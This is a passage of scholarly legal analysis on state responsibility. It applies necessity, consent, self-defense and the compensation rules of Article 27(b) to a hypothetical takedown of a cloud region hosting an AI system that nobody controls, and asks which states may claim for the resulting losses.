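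The Commission's commentary gives B some grounds to disagree. It requires the interest that A protects to outweigh all other considerations on a reasonable assessment of the competing interests, "whether these are individual or collective". B could argue that this assessment must count the harm to every hospital the takedown affected. It could also argue that harm across many countries impairs an interest of the international community as a whole, which Article 25 protects in every case. That argument might work for a region that supported health services across a continent, but it would be weak for one hospital, one bank and one registry.

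A may dispute the condition itself. Schaller doubts that customary law requires states to spare the essential interests of other states. In several of the older incidents that the Commission cited to support Article 25, the governments did not weigh one state's interests against another's. In 1837, for example, British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a ship supplying Canadian rebels. The two governments argued about how urgent the danger had been, not about whether it outweighed American interests. Schaller also cites research by Robert Sloane that traces the balancing requirement to national criminal law.

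C has the stronger argument before a court. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the International Court of Justice listed the conditions for necessity, including this one, and said they "reflect customary international law". Schaller objects that the Court cited no state practice for treating necessity as custom, and that both parties had already agreed on the criteria. This criticism of the reasoning is fair, but a tribunal is unlikely to drop a condition that the Court has endorsed, and dropping it would let A sacrifice C's hospitals to save its own.

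#### The extra 24 hours

Most pleas of necessity in international courts have failed on the "only way" condition. Lahmann describes the case law as so strict that a state can hardly ever succeed. The plea fails if A had another lawful means, even a slower or more expensive one. The Commission counts cooperation with other states and international organizations among those means, so A has to explain why it could not work through the cloud company, the company's home government or B.

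In the worked case, a narrower operation would have taken 48 hours instead of 72. This does not necessarily defeat the whole plea, because the rule about alternatives concerns otherwise lawful means, and the shorter operation would also have intruded on B. The more relevant rule is that necessity covers only conduct that was strictly necessary. On that reading, A can still defend the first 48 hours but not the last 24, and it owes full reparation for any loss the extra day caused to states whose rights it violated.

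C and E could reply that the 72-hour operation was a single act and plainly not the only way. A would answer that it did not know at the time that the shorter operation would work. Lahmann supports A on this point and argues that a tribunal should judge the choice on the information reasonably available when the state made it.

In return, Lahmann would expect states like A to have an emergency plan that starts with defensive steps on their own networks and moves to intrusive ones only when those fail. They should normally notify the state where the danger comes from before interfering there. A state that openly followed such a plan should get the benefit of the doubt, even if a later analysis finds a milder option. A plan that also identified the hospitals in each cloud region would be even better evidence, because it would show that A had looked for ways to spare them.

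#### When the acting state helped create the danger

Harm to the hospital defeats A's plea only against C, unless B's wider argument succeeds, but if A contributed to the danger, the plea fails against every state. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the Court refused Hungary's plea partly because Hungary had helped bring about the situation it complained of. The Commission requires the contribution to be substantial rather than incidental or peripheral.

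Suppose a company in A built the AI system and lost control of it. C would argue that A created the danger and then made C bear the harm of removing it. That argument would probably be enough if A's defense ministry had built the system. But a private developer's mistakes are not A's conduct, so C has to point to something A itself did or failed to do. For example, A's regulator may have known that the developer's safeguards had failed and let the system keep running. After the U.S. order to Anthropic in June 2026, a government with similar powers would find it hard to claim that it had no means of stopping a developer.

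The closest debate concerns poor cybersecurity. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an international expert group's restatement of the law on cyber operations, holds that a state may plead necessity even if it failed to protect its own systems. Lahmann finds the reasons for this unclear. The UN General Assembly asked states to protect critical information infrastructure as early as 2004, and UN expert groups have since repeated the request. Lahmann concludes that complete negligence that led to the emergency should rule out the plea.

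The same argument could apply to a government that did nothing to supervise AI developers, but it would be harder to make. Lahmann could point to two decades of UN statements about network security. A tribunal would want comparable evidence of what a responsible government does about AI systems that may escape control. It would also have to decide whether causing the danger is enough or whether A must have been at fault, and investment tribunals have split on this question.

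#### Other states that helped

A might have used access codes or malware from an ally. Article 16 makes a state responsible for knowingly helping another commit a wrongful act, if the act would also be wrongful for the helper to commit. Lahmann argues that, under the text of the Articles, a successful plea of necessity also protects the helper, because the act it assisted was not wrongful. Some scholars disagree and treat necessity as an excuse personal to the state in danger.

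If A's plea fails against C, C may also have a claim against the ally. C would have to prove that the ally actually knew of the circumstances that made the takedown wrongful. An ally that supplied the code without being told its purpose would probably not be responsible, although Lahmann warns that deliberate ignorance is no protection.

### Self-defense, consent and the Security Council

State A will need to rely on self-defense mainly if its takedown amounted to a use of force, for example by bombing the data center's power supply. Countermeasures cannot involve force, and in Schaller's view necessity cannot justify it either. Article 21 covers only lawful self-defense under the UN Charter, which requires an armed attack. States already disagree about whether an armed group acting without a state can carry out such an attack, so A would find it even harder to argue that software nobody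 controls had done so.

Self-defense would also be a weak answer to claims by C and E. It mainly justifies acts against the attacker, and the Commission expressly left open its effect on third states. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that the law of neutrality applies to every international armed conflict. A's right to defend itself does not by itself cancel its obligations to states outside the conflict.

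Consent is easier for A to use, but it waives only the rights of the state that gives it. If B agrees to the takedown, the takedown does not wrong B under Article 20, but C and E keep their rights. The Commission illustrates this with the customs union that Germany and Austria proposed in 1931. Austria's agreement could not have released Germany from its promise to respect Austrian independence, because Germany had made that promise to all the parties to the Treaty of Versailles.

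B must have actually agreed, through someone with authority to do so. A cannot argue that B would have agreed if asked. A must also stay within the limits of B's consent. If B allowed 48 hours, the last 24 hours of a 72-hour shutdown are wrongful toward B, just as foreign troops may not stay beyond the period their host agreed to.

B's consent may still weaken C's case in practice. Part of C's argument was that A hacked into servers instead of regulating them. If B invited A in, the takedown looks more like an ordinary closure by the host government, and C will find it harder to show that anyone violated C's sovereignty. C's best remaining complaint may be against B, if B failed to notify C as the ITU Constitution requires. B could hardly plead necessity for failing to notify, because the duty is meant for states that have decided to cut off service.

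The UN Security Council can give A wider protection. It can authorize action against a threat to international peace, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' Charter obligations prevail over their other treaty obligations. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, held in *Al-Jedda* (2007) that this priority extends to action the Council authorizes but does not require. A single authorization to disable the region could therefore justify A's conduct toward B, C and E. It would protect A only within its terms, so a resolution limited to measures strictly needed to stop the AI system might not cover the extra day.

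Article 50 of the Charter offers outside states little in exchange. It applies when the Council's preventive or enforcement measures against one state cause "special economic problems" for another. The affected state has a right to consult the Council about a solution, but no right to be paid. After the Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, Jordan and 20 other states asked for help under Article 50, and the Council had a committee examine their requests and recommend what to do.

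C, D and E might not even qualify for consultation. A measure against an AI system that nobody controls is not obviously a measure "against any state", though it would be if the resolution also targeted B for refusing to act. One bank's $20 million loss is also hardly an economic problem for a whole country, and canceled operations are not mainly an economic problem. Third states that depend on the region would do better to ask for a compensation clause while the Council is still drafting the resolution.

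### The result in the worked case

The table applies if A disabled the region remotely, without using force. It omits D because A probably broke no obligation to D and so has nothing to justify. If D finds a treaty right, its position will be close to C's, except that trouble at one bank is unlikely to count as serious harm to an essential interest.

| A's justification | Toward B (host) | Toward C (hospital, $6 million) | Toward E (registry, $4 million) |
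|---|---|---|---|
| Countermeasure | Possible if B broke a duty to A, but A's purpose is a poor fit | No defense | No defense |
| Necessity | Possible for the first 48 hours; fails if A contributed substantially to the danger | As for B, but also fails if patients suffered serious harm on a scale that matters to C as a whole | As for B; a three-day delay is unlikely to be serious enough to defeat it |
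| Self-defense | Doubtful without an armed attack | Left open by Article 21, and doubtful for the same reason | Left open by Article 21, and doubtful for the same reason |
| B's consent | Covers what B agreed to | No defense, though it weakens C's claim that A broke an obligation | No defense |
| Security Council authorization | Covers action within its terms | Covers action within its terms; at most, C may consult the Council | Covers action within its terms; at most, E may consult the Council |

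## Whether a justified act must still be paid for

If A proves necessity against C and E for the first 48 hours of the takedown, it owes no reparation for that time. But the hospital and the registry have still lost money, and somebody has to bear the loss.

Under Article 27 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a plea such as necessity is "without prejudice" to two matters, meaning it does not affect them. These are compliance with the obligation once the justification has ended (paragraph (a)) and "the question of compensation for any material loss" (paragraph (b)).

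### The obligation returns when the danger ends

A justification normally suspends an obligation without ending it. Paddeu's *Investment Tribunals, the Duty of Compensation in Cases of Necessity* gives the example of a state that must deliver ten tonnes of rice on the first day of every month. If an emergency lasts from 10 February to 15 July, necessity justifies missing the five deliveries from March to July. The state must deliver again on 1 August and is responsible from that date if it doesn't. Paragraph (b) concerns the other state's loss from the five missed deliveries.

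A's obligations to C and E return in the same way. If A's engineers confirm after 40 hours that the AI system has stopped, but A keeps the region offline for 72, necessity does not cover the remaining 32 hours. C and E can argue this even if a shorter operation was not possible at the start. A may reply that nobody can restart a cloud region at once. The London failure partly supports that reply, because service there returned hours after the power did.

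Under the commentary to Article 27, an obligation can also resume in part as an emergency recedes. If A could safely have restored the hospital's servers on the second day, it should have done so then.

### What the Commission settled and what it left open

The Commission explains in its commentary, which Paddeu examines closely, that payment under paragraph (b) is not reparation, since a justified act is not wrongful. C therefore cannot rely on Article 31 and needs another legal source for the debt. The Commission also treats "material loss" as narrower than the damage that reparation covers, because the paragraph concerns only how to adjust losses between the state that relies on a justification and "the State directly affected".

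C has a good answer if A argues from that last phrase that only B, where the servers were, was directly affected. To reach this stage, C must already have proved that A broke an obligation to C itself.

The Commission said that in certain situations compensation is "a proper condition" for letting a state rely on a justification, because the state could otherwise shift the cost of protecting its own interests onto innocent third parties. C and E fit that description well. B fits less well if it ignored a warning.

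The Commission did not specify which situations or justifications it meant. It left the states involved to agree on whether to pay and how much. If A refuses to negotiate, C may have no debt to enforce.

The Commission left this gap deliberately. Roberto Ago, its special rapporteur when it first drafted the rule on necessity in 1980, favored a duty to pay, as did several other members and James Crawford, who led the final revision. According to Paddeu, none of them wanted to define the duty too precisely, because states had rarely faced the question and it could arise in very different situations.

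The International Law Commission widened the clause during drafting. Its first full draft left open the question of compensation for acts justified by consent, force majeure, distress or necessity, but did not cover countermeasures or self-defense. By 1999 the clause, then numbered Article 35, applied to every justification in the chapter, and the draft had gained the paragraph on when the obligation resumes.

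### How investment tribunals have answered

Most decisions on this question come from arbitrations that foreign companies brought against states under investment treaties. Many concern Argentina, which took emergency measures during its financial crisis of 2001 and 2002 and then pleaded necessity. The table draws on Paddeu's review of the awards.

| Decision | Did necessity succeed? | View on compensation | Did that view affect the outcome? |
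|---|---|---|---|
| *CMS* award (2005) | No | Argentina would owe it | No |
| *LG&E* (2006 and 2007) | Yes | None for the period of necessity | Yes |
| *Enron* and *Sempra* awards (2007) | No | The parties agree on it or the tribunal decides | No |
| *CMS* annulment (2007) | Not for the committee to decide afresh | Article 27(b) leaves the question open | No |
| *BG Group* (2007) | No | The investment treaty itself could require it | No |
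| *Sempra* annulment (2010) | Not for the committee to decide afresh | Necessity does not rule it out | No |
| *EDF* (2012), upheld in 2016 | No | Part of the test for necessity | Partly, since Argentina had also contributed to the crisis |
| *Urbaser* (2016) | Yes | None stated; the investors were mainly to blame for their own loss | No |
| *South American Silver* (2018) | Not as a reason to withhold payment for expropriated property | Necessity does not rule it out | Unclear, since the rules on expropriation already require payment |

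*LG&E* is the only case whose outcome plainly depended on whether a justified act must still be compensated. The tribunal accepted that Argentina had been in a state of necessity from December 2001 to April 2003, and it excluded losses from that period from the damages.

Paddeu reads even that decision as denying any duty to compensate, whereas Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the International Law Commission, lists it in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation* among the awards that accepted necessity but left the question of compensation open. The tribunal's remarks about Article 27(b) were cautious, but Paddeu's reading fits the result better because Argentina did not have to pay for the period of necessity.

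None of these decisions binds a tribunal hearing C's claim. In April the International Law Commission adopted, on first reading, a draft conclusion titled "Absence of legally binding precedent in international law" (*Daily Bulletin*, 2026). The awards also concern companies that sued under treaties made to protect them, and C and E have no such treaty in the worked case. The awards matter mainly for their reasoning, which Paddeu finds thin on both sides.

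### Payment as a condition of necessity

The *EDF* tribunal took the view that would be least favorable to A. It treated payment as part of the test for necessity, so Argentina had to show that it had either restored the company's earlier position when it could or compensated the company. Argentina objected that the tribunal had invented this requirement. A committee reviewing the award disagreed in 2016, calling the requirement "inherent in the very concept of necessity" because necessity is always temporary.

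Necessity lets a state break a promise to someone who did nothing wrong, so it is reasonable to make the state pay compensation. The Commission's phrase "a proper condition" supports this view. Having to pay for the hospital's third day offline would also give A a reason to look for the 48-hour operation.

The rule would be harsh on a state that refuses to pay. If A refused, its plea would fail, the whole takedown would become wrongful toward C and E, and A would owe them full reparation instead of compensation for material loss alone.

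The rule could also, oddly, leave C and E unsure for years whether the takedown had been lawful, because that would depend on whether A eventually paid. Article 25 does not mention payment either.

Paddeu objects that the committee confused the two paragraphs of Article 27. Because necessity is temporary, the state must comply again under paragraph (a) once the emergency is over. It does not follow that the state must pay for what happened during the emergency. In the rice example, the state promised to deliver rice but did not promise to pay if it failed to deliver.

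This objection to the committee's reasoning seems right. It does not refute the argument from fairness, but a tribunal that wanted to add a condition to Article 25 would need better authority than the fact that the plea is temporary.

### Payment under custom or a general principle of law

The *CMS* tribunal reached a similar result for different reasons. It held that Article 27(b) established "the appropriate rule of international law on this issue" and that the principles of most domestic legal systems, none of which it named, also required payment. Two years later an annulment committee, which reviews awards only for serious defects, pointed out that Article 27(b) leaves open whether compensation is owed.

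The committee annulled only a finding on another clause of the treaty, so Paddeu is wrong to count this mistake among the reasons for the annulment. Argentina still had to pay. What the tribunal said about compensation made no difference, because it had rejected the plea of necessity.

#### The case of the ship and the dock

The tribunal could have cited *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910), a well-known American case. In November 1905, a steamship was tied to a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a violent storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they wore through, and the waves threw it repeatedly against the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but held the shipowner liable for $500 of damage, because the owner had saved the ship by letting it damage the dock.

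Similarly, under section 904 of the German Civil Code, owners must put up with interference with their property if it is needed to avert a much greater danger, but they can claim compensation.

C can build a strong argument on these rules, which made the person who benefited pay although the conduct was reasonable, or even permitted. A's effort to keep itself safe harmed a hospital in C, just as the shipowner's effort to keep the ship safe damaged the dock.

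#### Why the comparison may fail

These rules apply to private people, and domestic law is much less consistent when a government destroys property in an emergency. In 1952 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing for oil terminals the Army had destroyed in Manila as Japanese forces approached. In 1964 the House of Lords held that the British government did owe compensation for oil installations its forces had destroyed in Burma, but Parliament then retroactively canceled the right to payment. A can argue that these cases are closer to its own and show no common principle.

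C would also have to satisfy the International Law Commission's conclusions on general principles of law, adopted on second reading in April 2026. These deal separately with whether a principle is common to the world's various legal systems and whether it can be transposed to the international one. A few American and German authorities would not prove the first point. On the second, A would say that states deliberately left the question open in Article 27(b), and that a tribunal should not settle it by borrowing a domestic rule about damage to docks.

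The comparison also assumes that only the party that acted benefited. The shipowner saved only the ship, but an AI system that nobody controls might have threatened C as well as A. If so, A did not make others bear a loss for its safety alone. Maritime law has an old rule for shared danger, called general average. If the captain throws some cargo overboard to save the voyage, everyone whose property survives helps cover the loss.

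By that reasoning, A would pay only part of the hospital's $6 million, and other states that were in danger would also pay part. No tribunal has applied the rule to necessity between states, but it is still a sensible basis for a settlement. A would need evidence that C was in danger.

### Necessity as an excuse

A's duty to compensate C is easier to explain if necessity is only an excuse. A justification makes conduct lawful, whereas an excuse leaves it wrongful but removes some of the consequences. On this view, A wronged C, but because of necessity it owes C only compensation for material loss.

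This is attractive because C could claim compensation under the ordinary duty of reparation, limited to material loss, without needing a special rule about paying for lawful acts. Russia seems to have had something like this in mind in 2000, when it accepted that compensation might follow a plea of necessity but said this assumed that the plea exempted a state from responsibility rather than precluding wrongfulness.

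The text of the Articles counts against treating necessity as an excuse, because Chapter V covers circumstances that preclude wrongfulness and the commentary says that payment under Article 27(b) is not reparation. Paddeu adds that most states that support the plea of necessity classify it as a justification, and that states plead it that way in court. Defenders of the excuse view must also explain why necessity removes the duty to pay for some damage but not the rest.

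C might still use the theory as an alternative argument, particularly against an ally that gave A access codes. Under the current text, though, it is the argument for payment that C would find hardest to win.

### The case against a general duty

A's best answer starts from the normal rule that whoever suffers a loss from lawful conduct bears it. States routinely cause each other such losses, for example by raising interest rates or closing airports. Any duty to pay for lawful conduct is therefore an exception, and C has to prove that states have accepted it.

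To prove a rule of custom, C would need to show a general practice among states, together with evidence that they follow it because they believe the law requires it. Lawyers call that belief *opinio juris*. Paddeu looked for both and found that just over a dozen states, out of nearly 200, had expressed any view on compensation in these cases:

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Accepted in comments to the Commission or the UN that necessity may lead to a duty to pay | Germany, Russia, United Kingdom |
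| Acknowledged a duty in litigation | Hungary, Slovakia |
| Endorsed the clause only in general terms | Denmark for the Nordic countries, Netherlands, Poland |
| Wanted a more specific clause, fearing it would undercut the justifications | Austria |
| Rejected payment, in comments or in litigation | Argentina, Chile, France, Zimbabwe |
| Offered payment in one case without a clear position on the duty | Bolivia |

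This is far too little to establish a general practice, and the answers conflict. Paddeu accepts that the threshold may be lower for rare emergencies, since states have few chances to build a practice, but concludes that the evidence does not meet even a lower threshold.

C can answer that A applies a stricter standard to the duty to pay than to the plea of necessity. As Schaller pointed out, little state practice supports necessity either. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the International Court of Justice treated necessity as customary law, and both governments accepted that a state pleading it should pay compensation. C could argue that A can plead necessity only if it accepts that condition. This is probably C's best legal argument, though it stretches what the Court decided.

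It also matters which state acts. France and Germany both accept the plea in cyber emergencies, but Germany told the Commission in 1998 that compensation might be due in cases of necessity, while France rejected the whole idea. If A were Germany, C could quote that comment against it, whereas France could show that it had opposed the duty from the start.

Many scholars who doubt that the duty exists still think payment would be fair. Paddeu also takes the unfairness seriously, noting that powerful states have abused necessity. But a tribunal needs the parties' consent to decide a case on fairness alone. If A and C agree to arbitrate, C should try to have the agreement give the tribunal that power.

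### What the older cases prove

Lawyers who support a duty to pay usually cite a handful of older cases. In most of these, someone paid or was told to pay, but it is hard to find one in which necessity was the legal reason for the payment.

#### Hungary's offer in 1997

*Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* is the most important case. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary pleaded necessity and abandoned the project after Czechoslovakia had completed part of the works. Slovakia, which had inherited the project, wanted to be paid for that work.

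Hungary told the International Court of Justice that necessity would let a state avoid responsibility, "though not the requirement to make appropriate compensation". Slovakia agreed that payment was a matter of fairness and common sense, but warned that states might use such payments to buy their way out of their obligations.

The Court rejected Hungary's plea, so it did not need to decide whether Hungary would still have owed compensation if the plea had succeeded. The Court only noted Hungary's concession that it would have. The Commission then cited Hungary's position in its 2001 commentary, and the *CMS* tribunal cited the case four years later, giving one state's concession more authority than it originally had.

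That concession also helped Hungary, because a plea of necessity looks more reasonable when it comes with an offer to pay. The concession is still evidence of what two governments thought the law required, but it does not commit A, which has made no such offer.

#### Tugboats, concessions and houses

*Orr and Laubenheimer* (1900) looks closer to the hospital's case, because the claimants, two Americans who shipped bananas from Nicaragua, were bystanders. In 1894 a Nicaraguan general took two of their tugboats to carry troops against a rebellion. The arbitrator said that in an emergency a government may use any private property it finds but must afterwards pay for all the damage, and called this "the law the world over".

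However, Nicaragua had agreed in advance not to dispute its liability, so the arbitrator only had to set the amount. Paddeu also finds a better explanation in the law of angary, an old rule that let a state at war use neutral property if it paid the owner in full. A switched off machines that the hospital was renting, but did not use the hospital's property.

In the *Orinoco* case (1905), Venezuela had canceled a French company's concession because Colombia claimed much of the land and was threatening force, and local people were revolting against the company's monopoly. The umpire held that the danger allowed Venezuela to cancel the contract, but that a "duty of compensation" took its place, which is very nearly the rule C wants.

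But the umpire had authority to apply equity and "good conscience" as well as law. The case also fits the ordinary rule that a state must pay when it expropriates foreign property for a public purpose. C will have trouble relying on that rule, since A took nothing from the hospital and had the region running again after three days.

The *Bulgarian Property* report (1926) concerned families from the Bulgarian minority whom Greece had moved out of their homes to house Greek refugees from Turkey. A League of Nations commission of inquiry thought it impossible to move the refugees out, and recommended that Greece pay the owners the value of their property.

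This is the most plausible of the three, because Greece had protected one group at the expense of another that had done nothing wrong. But the commission spoke of force majeure instead of necessity, and the League had not told it to apply any particular law. Michael Akehurst, a British international lawyer, read the commission's recommendation as a political compromise.

#### The *Neptune*

The oldest case, that of the *Neptune*, contains the clearest statement in favor of payment. In April 1795 the British navy seized the *Neptune*, an American ship carrying rice and other goods from Charleston to Bordeaux. The British government bought the cargo at its invoice price plus ten percent, but the owner demanded the price the cargo would have sold for in Bordeaux. Britain argued, among other things, that it had faced a famine.

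William Pinkney, one of five commissioners who heard the claim, wrote that even if Britain could force neutrals to sell, it could not force them to accept worse terms than they would have had elsewhere. But he alone took that position. The majority had already found that the conditions for necessity were not met, and the commission could apply "justice" and "equity" as well as law.

These cases show that governments and arbitrators have long thought it wrong to leave an innocent party with the whole loss. But none directly holds that a state with a valid plea of necessity must pay, and a tribunal that followed Paddeu's method would give them little weight as proof of customary law.

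### Countermeasures, self-defense and the other justifications

As worded, Article 27(b) covers all six justifications in its chapter. In 2001 the Netherlands asked the Commission to limit it to force majeure, distress and necessity. That request made sense because the Commission wanted to protect innocent parties. A state that suffers a lawful countermeasure broke the law first, and a state that suffers lawful self-defense attacked someone.

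B would therefore have a weak claim to compensation if A proved a valid countermeasure against it. C and E would not need Article 27(b) in that case, because a countermeasure against B is no defense to their claims.

The duty to pay is less clear when the justification is self-defense. If self-defense can justify harm to a state that took no part in the attack, C and E would be as innocent as they are under necessity, and the argument for paying them would be just as strong.

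The *Caroline* affair gives a hint of how a government might see this. When Lord Ashburton wrote to the U.S. government in 1842 about the ship British forces had destroyed, he originally said that if the boat had been innocent private property, "compensation for its loss might perhaps have been admitted". He then withdrew the letter and sent another without that paragraph. Paddeu rightly gives this little weight as evidence of law, since Britain neither paid nor admitted a duty to pay. It does suggest that British officials saw a difference between the rebels' supplier and a bystander.

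Consent raises fewer problems, because B can ask for payment before it agrees to the takedown. Security Council authorization is not one of the six justifications that Article 27(b) covers. If the Council authorized the takedown, C and E could not use that paragraph even to raise the question of payment.

### The Commission returns to the question in 2026

The Commission now has a chance to fill the gap. In 2025 it took up the topic of compensation for damage caused by internationally wrongful acts and appointed the Latvian lawyer Mārtiņš Paparinskis as special rapporteur (International Law Commission, *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts*, 2026). The first report concentrated on Article 36, which covers such compensation.

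Chile proposed adding Article 27(b). Oyarzábal welcomed the proposal in the Commission's debate on 10 July 2026 and said that two other members, George Galindo and August Reinisch, had taken the same view the day before. Oyarzábal argued that the 2001 solution, which left payment to agreement between states, doesn't work when a private investor brings the claim, because a tribunal then has to decide. He asked Paparinskis to clarify when a duty to pay arises and how to calculate the amount.

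The Commission designed the 2001 solution for disputes between governments, which is what C and E face. They would still benefit from a clear rule, because they have no other recourse if A will not negotiate.

In 1980 Chile told the United Nations that a state acting in necessity should owe no compensation. It may want the Commission to confirm that, so its proposal doesn't mean that it now supports a duty to pay. Paparinskis may not favor a duty either, since Paddeu lists a 2013 article by Paparinskis among the works expressing doubt that one exists.

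The topic's title is another obstacle because it covers damage from wrongful acts, whereas Article 27(b) matters when the act was not wrongful. The Commission could widen the topic or treat the paragraph as a related question, but a member who opposes Chile's proposal could easily object that it falls outside the topic.

Oyarzábal's speech also contained some support for A. Oyarzábal favored a safeguard against crippling awards and asked whether a state's legitimate public purpose should affect the amount of compensation. Stopping an AI system that nobody controls would be a strong example of such a purpose.

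The Commission finished its debate on 14 July and adopted the chapter on compensation for its annual report on 29 July. The chapter records work in progress and creates no duty to pay. Governments began discussing the annual report in the General Assembly's legal committee on 26 October (Sixth Committee, *Report of the International Law Commission*, 2026). Anyone preparing a claim should check what A said there, because an official statement about what the law requires is evidence of *opinio juris*, and so few states have provided such evidence that even a handful of new statements could matter.

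A binding answer is unlikely soon. Oyarzábal would prefer principles, guidelines or conclusions rather than draft articles. Like the Articles themselves, such a text would guide a tribunal but would not bind A.

### What each position means for the worked case

C and E have lost $10 million between them. If their losses built up evenly over the 72 hours, they lost about $6.7 million in the first 48 hours and $3.3 million in the last 24. Assuming that necessity does not cover the last day, A owes the $3.3 million as reparation whichever position is right. The dispute over Article 27(b) is about the other $6.7 million.

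| Position | A owes C | A owes E | Total | If A refuses to pay for the first 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment is a condition of necessity | $6 million | $4 million | $10 million | The plea fails and the whole takedown is wrongful |
| Custom or a general principle requires payment | $6 million | $4 million | $10 million | The takedown stays lawful, but A breaks a separate duty to pay |
| Necessity is only an excuse | $6 million | $4 million | $10 million | A fails to make the limited reparation it owes |
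| No general duty exists | $2 million | $1.3 million | $3.3 million | A breaks no obligation |

The table counts all of each loss as material loss. If a tribunal accepted that all 72 hours were necessary, the full $10 million would depend on Article 27(b), and A would owe nothing under the last position. If patients in C suffered harm serious enough to defeat the plea, C could claim the full $6 million as reparation without relying on Article 27(b).

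A probably has nothing to justify toward D, so the bank's $20 million stays outside the dispute. If D found a treaty right, the narrow term "material loss" could hurt D more than the others, because $12 million of its claim is lost profit.

On the current evidence, a tribunal applying the usual test for custom would probably find no general duty to pay. C and E should therefore argue first that the necessity defense fails, or that it covers less than A says, and claim full reparation for any harm the defense does not cover. They should plead Article 27(b) in the alternative, starting with anything A has said in favor of payment.

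## Who may claim for a hospital, a bank or a government

In a dispute between governments, states C, D and E bring the claims, rather than the hospital, the bank and the registry. A state may claim for a wrong to itself or to one of its nationals. Claiming for a national usually takes longer, because that person or company must normally first try the courts of the state accused of the wrong.

Under Article 42 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state counts as injured if another state broke an obligation owed to it individually, such as A's obligation not to interfere with E's governmental functions. If the obligation is owed to a group of states, a member of the group counts as injured if the breach "specially affects" it. The International Law Commission gives the example of pollution on the high seas, which may break a duty owed to every party to the law of the sea convention but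 close the fisheries of only one or two.

C, D and E could use that rule if B had closed the region without notifying the ITU's members. B would have owed notice to nearly every state in the world, but only a few had customers in the region who needed it.

If necessity justifies the first 48 hours, C should ask A expressly for payment under Article 27(b). If A has a duty to pay and refuses, C can complain of that breach.

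### When a public body's loss is the state's own

The registry is the easy case because it is a government office, so E itself lost the $4 million and can claim without anyone first suing in A. The same applies to a ministry, or to a central bank that is an organ of the state.

Who may claim for the hospital depends on how C set it up. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection with commentaries* (2006) cover a state's claims for injuries to its nationals and companies, but not for injuries to parts of the state. They do not usually cover a city government, or a university that the state funds and ultimately controls, though the rules on state organs may protect such bodies. A hospital that C's health ministry runs is also part of the state, so C would claim for its own loss.

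If the hospital is an independent foundation, however, C would have to claim for it as one of its nationals, because draft article 13 extends the rules on companies to foundations, universities and other legal persons. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court, held that Péter Pázmány University in Budapest was a Hungarian national and could recover its property under a peace treaty. Public funding does not settle whether a body is treated as a national, since the Commission expects even a foreign company with mainly public capital to use the local courts first.

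C could still complain that A violated C's own sovereignty, but A would answer that the $6 million belonged to the hospital. C should also check whether it has ever told a court that the hospital was an independent body whose mistakes were not C's responsibility, because A will quote any such statement.

C may want to add claims for injured patients, but it would do better to present them separately. When a claim combines harm to the state with harm to its nationals, a tribunal decides which is preponderant, and if it is the harm to nationals, they must have tried the local courts first. Switzerland lost on this point in *Interhandel* (1959). It complained of a treaty breach toward itself and of a wrong to a Swiss company, but the International Court of Justice found that the claim was mainly about the company, which had not finished its case in the American courts. Asking only for a declaration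 that A broke the law would not necessarily avoid this requirement, because draft article 14 applies the same test to such requests.

### Which state may claim for the bank

D would claim for the bank through diplomatic protection. This is only a procedure, so D still needs to identify an obligation that A breached.

The Permanent Court said in 1924 that a state taking up a national's case is asserting its own right. The International Law Commission calls this a fiction, partly because the person must normally keep the same nationality from the injury until the state presents the claim. That requirement would make little sense if only the state had been injured.

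Under draft article 9, a company normally has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated. The rule comes from *Barcelona Traction*, which concerned a company incorporated in Toronto. In submissions to the International Court of Justice (1970), Belgium said that its nationals held 88 percent of the shares and that Canada had stopped protecting the company in 1952. Belgium still could not claim in Canada's place. The Court feared that if shareholders' governments could claim, many of them would do so over a single injury to a large company.

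If a parent company in another state, F, owns the bank, F cannot claim for the lost value of the parent's shares. D holds the claim, even if F's government cares more about the bank.

An exception covers companies with almost no connection to the state where they are registered. It applies only if foreigners control the company, it has no substantial business in that state, and its management and financial control are both in one other state. A bank with branches and depositors in D does not qualify, but an online bank registered in D might if it does all its business elsewhere and its management and financial control are both in F. F would then replace D as the claimant. If the financial control were in a different state from the management, D would keep the claim.

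The bank should avoid changing its nationality before D presents the claim. A sale of shares normally doesn't change it, but reincorporating abroad creates a new company with a new nationality. In the *Orinoco Steamship Company* case, a British company transferred its claim against Venezuela to an American successor, and the umpire allowed the claim only because a treaty permitted it. D also loses the claim if the bank becomes a company of State A after D presents it. But D may still claim if the bank ceases to exist because of the outage.

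#### The bank's foreign shareholders

Under draft article 11, F may claim for an injury to the bank only if the bank has ceased to exist under D's law for a reason unrelated to the injury, or if the bank had the nationality of the state that harmed it and that state had required it to incorporate there to do business. Neither condition is met in the worked case.

Draft article 12 covers injury to rights that belong to the shareholders themselves, such as the right to vote at meetings or to receive a declared dividend. The outage did not take away either of these rights.

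The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2007) shows how firmly the Court separates these rights. Diallo was a Guinean businessman who ran two companies incorporated in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, until the authorities arrested and expelled him. Guinea brought claims for his personal rights, his rights as a shareholder and the rights of the two companies. The Court let the first two claims proceed. It rejected the third by fourteen votes to one, according to *Judgment* (2007), a notice published the same day.

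Guinea had argued that it could claim on behalf of the companies because their own state was the one accused of harming them. The Court rejected this argument, which leaves F with very little basis for a claim, since F's company was not even incorporated in the state that caused the outage. *Diallo and the Draft Articles* (2007) describes the Court's view as rather restrictive.

#### The company that owns the servers

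Cloud providers often operate through local subsidiaries, as the company in *Barcelona Traction* did. That company, based in Toronto, built its electricity business in Catalonia through subsidiaries, some incorporated in Canada and others in Spain (International Court of Justice, 1970).

If the provider's subsidiary is incorporated in B and owns the servers that A disabled, B may claim for the subsidiary. The parent company's home state cannot claim just because the parent earned less. If the parent owns the servers directly, its home state may claim. If the provider is a company from A, it generally has to rely on A's own law, because diplomatic protection is for companies that another state has harmed.

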